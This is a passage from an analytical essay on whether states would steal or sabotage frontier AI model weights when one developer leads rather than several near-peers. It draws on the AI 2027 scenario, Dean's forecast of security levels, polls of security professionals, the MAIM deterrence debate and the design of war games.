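Anthropic can also change the policy, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most revisions may have been minor, but a foreign state planning several years ahead would have little reason to treat the current commitments as fixed.

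## Forecasts, expert polls and scenarios of theft

Because so few thefts have become public, much of the debate relies on informed people's predictions. The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. Dean's security forecast supplements it.

### A theft in early 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. China's best developer is about six months behind. The authors made the company fictional to avoid singling out a real one, and they assume its lead rather than argue for it.

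In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI has made its research 50% faster by early 2026. In mid-2026, China's leaders begin merging the country's AI companies into a national project. Chinese spies already steal OpenBrain's methods regularly, and now step up their plans to steal the weights. They expect only one chance, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal.

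In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model that triples the speed of its research, and keeps it in-house. China steals it in February. OpenBrain notices, and the US government sends military and intelligence staff to help protect the company. The government also launches cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails, because it waited too long and hadn't infiltrated the right places.

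In this story, China steals because it is falling behind while AI speeds up American research, not because OpenBrain is the sole leader. The authors considered a second theft but left it out, partly because China was by then only two or three months behind and had less to gain. OpenBrain still led at that point, so by the authors' reasoning, how much effort a theft was worth depended on how far behind the thief was.

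In the scenario, China doesn't consider stealing from one of OpenBrain's competitors instead. Under the contest model, that omission is reasonable only if the competitors are about as well defended as OpenBrain.

Dean's supplement quantifies OpenBrain's defences. He assigns a company a security level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the class of attacker that level corresponds to from stealing them within two months. He rates the security of its methods on a separate scale.

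| Date | Level for weights | Level for methods | Staff with access to the latest secrets | Staff leaking them to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The share of these employees who leak secrets, as spies or under coercion, starts at 0.5% and reaches 1% in 2026. Dean says 0.5% is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. Five spies in that group is plausible given what historians know, but the rate depends heavily on how many people he counts, and would be 1% if the same five were among the top 500. Today's spy services also lack the appeal of communism. The Manhattan Project became the sole leader in its field, so its rate can't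 show how many spies a project with near-peers would have had.

In Dean's forecast, the rate rises because governments pay more attention to AI, not because OpenBrain pulls further ahead. China tries harder still in 2027, but by then AI has taken over much of the research, which lets OpenBrain cut the number of people with access from 2,000 to 200. The number of leakers falls from 20 to one. The defences eventually outpace China's efforts, but only after China has stolen the model.

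### How the forecast compares with 2026

| Step | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months in early 2026 |
| China's lag | About 6 months | 3–8 months in general ability, depending on the measure |
| Security for weights, end of 2026 | Level 3 | At or just below SL3 |
| Chinese AI companies | Merging from mid-2026 | Still releasing separate models |
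| Theft of weights | February 2027 | None public by early December 2026 |

The figure for the lead comes from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts. The forecasters found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and that the American race was closer than they had expected. One reader objected that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, since each was ahead in different areas.

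The forecast did well on security and China's lag, but badly on whether there would be a sole leader. Its rating for December 2026 is close to what outside reviewers reportedly gave OpenAI and Anthropic, although Dean's scale differs slightly from theirs. Some forecasters always doubted that there would be a Chinese national project. A small play-money market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave it a 9% chance.

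In the scenario, OpenBrain first withholds a dangerous model in January 2027, but Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. If China is as interested in such models as the scenario supposes, it had a reason to attempt a theft ten months earlier than in the scenario, though no attempt has become public.

### What security professionals expected

Dean based several of his estimates on anonymous polls of security professionals. The larger poll took place at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered.

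| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 6 (22%) | 6 | 15 |

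The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability of theft. Someone who thought a theft 55% likely and someone who was certain of it would both have agreed. If the 27 were a random sample of security professionals, the true share who agree could plausibly be from 59% to 89%. But the sample wasn't random, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than their colleagues do.

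The question was also about any US company, so the answers don't show whether a sole leader is in more danger. A respondent could have agreed because attackers had several badly defended companies to choose from.

A second poll, in January 2025, asked about ten people for probabilities. On average they gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected staff to avoid this. For a Chinese project they gave 32%. If each researcher independently has a chance r of being compromised, the chance of at least one is

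1 − (1 − r)²⁰⁰

and 51% corresponds to r ≈ 0.36%. This is a little below Dean's starting rate of 0.5%, which would imply a 63% chance, and well below his peak of 1%, which would imply 87%. The respondents were imagining a carefully selected group, so the figures are reasonably consistent. They also suggest that a merged government project would be hard to keep free of spies even if its computers were very secure.

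Dean departed from the poll in other places. Respondents gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean forecast SL5 for the weights by the end of 2027, because AI progresses faster and the government is more involved in his scenario. Respondents gave a 47% chance that the government would discover a theft within a month, and in his scenario it does. These choices are defensible in a story that must pick one outcome at each step, but the finished timeline doesn't represent the respondents' view.

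### Other forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar warning before AI 2027, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wanted the US to treat model weights as state secrets. A 2026 review, *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard*, accepts that the very best models have stayed proprietary, as he expected. But it grades a broader version of that prediction, because the essay's security proposals depend on the broader version. This seems fair, since stealing a model adds little when open-weight models are close behind.

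The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed frontier model within a year. It gives no probability and doesn't say whether the thief would be a state or which lab would be the target. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts since 2018, 33 came fully true, but only two of the ten from 2025 did. The graded forecasts cover topics from films to chip companies, so their record is a poor guide to the chance of this theft.

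Forecasts of Chinese progress are more useful for estimating what a theft would add. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel expected an open-weight model as capable as Mythos in mid-December on average, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. In October, GLM-5.3 was still a few points below Mythos on Epoch AI's hacking index. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's general index by March 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At the earlier rate of 8 points every four months, a Chinese model that only just reached 160 would be about seven months behind Fable 5.2, so a theft would still add something.

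### Sabotage as a reason to attack the leader

A state might attack a leader whose model it couldn't use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival become dominant through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to make it stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and on ways to check each other's projects.

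A state without the chips to run a stolen model has little reason to steal one, but it may have a strong reason to stop a rival. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that such a state might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

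Near-peers protect a country against sabotage much better than against theft, because a saboteur who wants to stop all its frontier work has to succeed against every leader. Suppose, as in the contest model, that each developer spends 100 on defence, and let M be what the state gains from stopping all of them. Against a sole leader, an attack is worthwhile once M is above 100. Against three near-peers, the expected gain from spending a on each is

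M × (a/(a + 100))³ − 3a

which is negative at every level of spending until M reaches 2,025. With a prize of 400, the state would spend 100 on sabotaging a sole leader and nothing on sabotaging three near-peers. The effort claim therefore holds more clearly for sabotage than for theft.

The difference would be smaller if the state gained from slowing just one of the three. The state could also attack something they share. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years, which would hurt every developer at once.

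#### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism is about whether the threat of sabotage would make a leader hold back:

- Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that stopping voluntarily costs a country about as much as losing its project to an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force it to spend on protection and push it towards less alarming methods.
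- Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The reply is that fully automated AI research would be a clear enough line, and that vague threats can also deter.
- They also think fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what is at stake.

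These objections matter less for the effort claim than for MAIM. If a leader suffered constant attacks and carried on anyway, deterrence would have failed, but the effort claim would still be true.

Two other objections matter more here. One is that a state may not know when a rival is close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM paper admits, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says a key assumption is that states can monitor progress and stop it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but a state that can't see who leads would also struggle to concentrate its sabotage on the leader.

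The other objection is that leads are too small to alarm rivals. Wildeford and Delaney note that China has been only about six months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, and they expect this to take months or years, long enough for rivals to act. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that China might consider strikes on American data centres if it expected to reach superintelligence three months after the United States. All these writers are discussing one country's lead over another, not one company's lead over its competitors.

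#### Theft instead of sabotage

Theft and sabotage are partly substitutes. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive. One reader of their essay, defending MAIM, called theft arguably a kind of sabotage because it also shrinks the rival's lead. Delaney adds that China might never need to attack if it could still steal weights well into a period of automated research, although its shortage of chips could leave it behind even with the same models.

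Better security could therefore lead a rival to switch from theft to sabotage. Delaney lists leaving out SL5 among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour, because without it countries could see into each other's projects and missile strikes would be less likely. If a sole leader had enough security to stop a top-priority theft, that might also convince a rival that it has no peaceful way to catch up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient, so that conflict is less attractive. Having several capable developers might contribute to that.

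Delaney puts numbers on the argument, assuming for simplicity that the US leads and China is the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the US will then back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

Delaney describes this as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his second step already requires the attacks to cause a six-month delay, so by his own definition the chance of that delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The higher figure is also the relevant one for a leading developer, which would suffer the attacks whether or not its government later gave in. The estimate is still one person's judgement, and because he treats the US as a single actor, it can't show how the risk changes with the number of American leaders.

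### How independent these judgements are

The people making these forecasts know each other and read each other's work. Delaney's essay thanks Khoja, Daniel Kokotajlo (who runs the AI Futures Project), and Hadshar and Davidson (who wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project). The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists Delaney and Hadshar among the reviewers of AI 2027 and thanks David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, for early ideas.

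Shared sources make a group's agreement less informative. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 27 people and a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, that is about three. The overlap hasn't stopped them from disagreeing about whether sabotage would work or how large leads will be. But they mostly reason about one American project or about the US as a whole, so they rarely ask what would change if several companies were level.

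### War games

No published war game from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made players choose between stealing from one AI leader and stealing from several near-peers. The AI Futures Project has run the best-known exercise more than 30 times. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when one American company has built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has already stolen its weights. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The cyberattacks suggest that players see hacking as an obvious move in a close race. But the games can't show that a sole leader attracts more hacking, because every game starts with a sole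 leader whose weights have already been stolen.

A small change to the design would test the claim. The organisers could start the game before the theft and separately vary whether one or three American companies lead and whether China is three or twelve months behind. The players running Chinese intelligence would divide a limited number of hacking teams and spies among the companies, or use them on something other than AI. Thirty games would give seven or eight of each version, enough to reveal a large difference but not a modest one. The organisers would also need players who hadn't read AI 2027, since those who had might repeat its plot.
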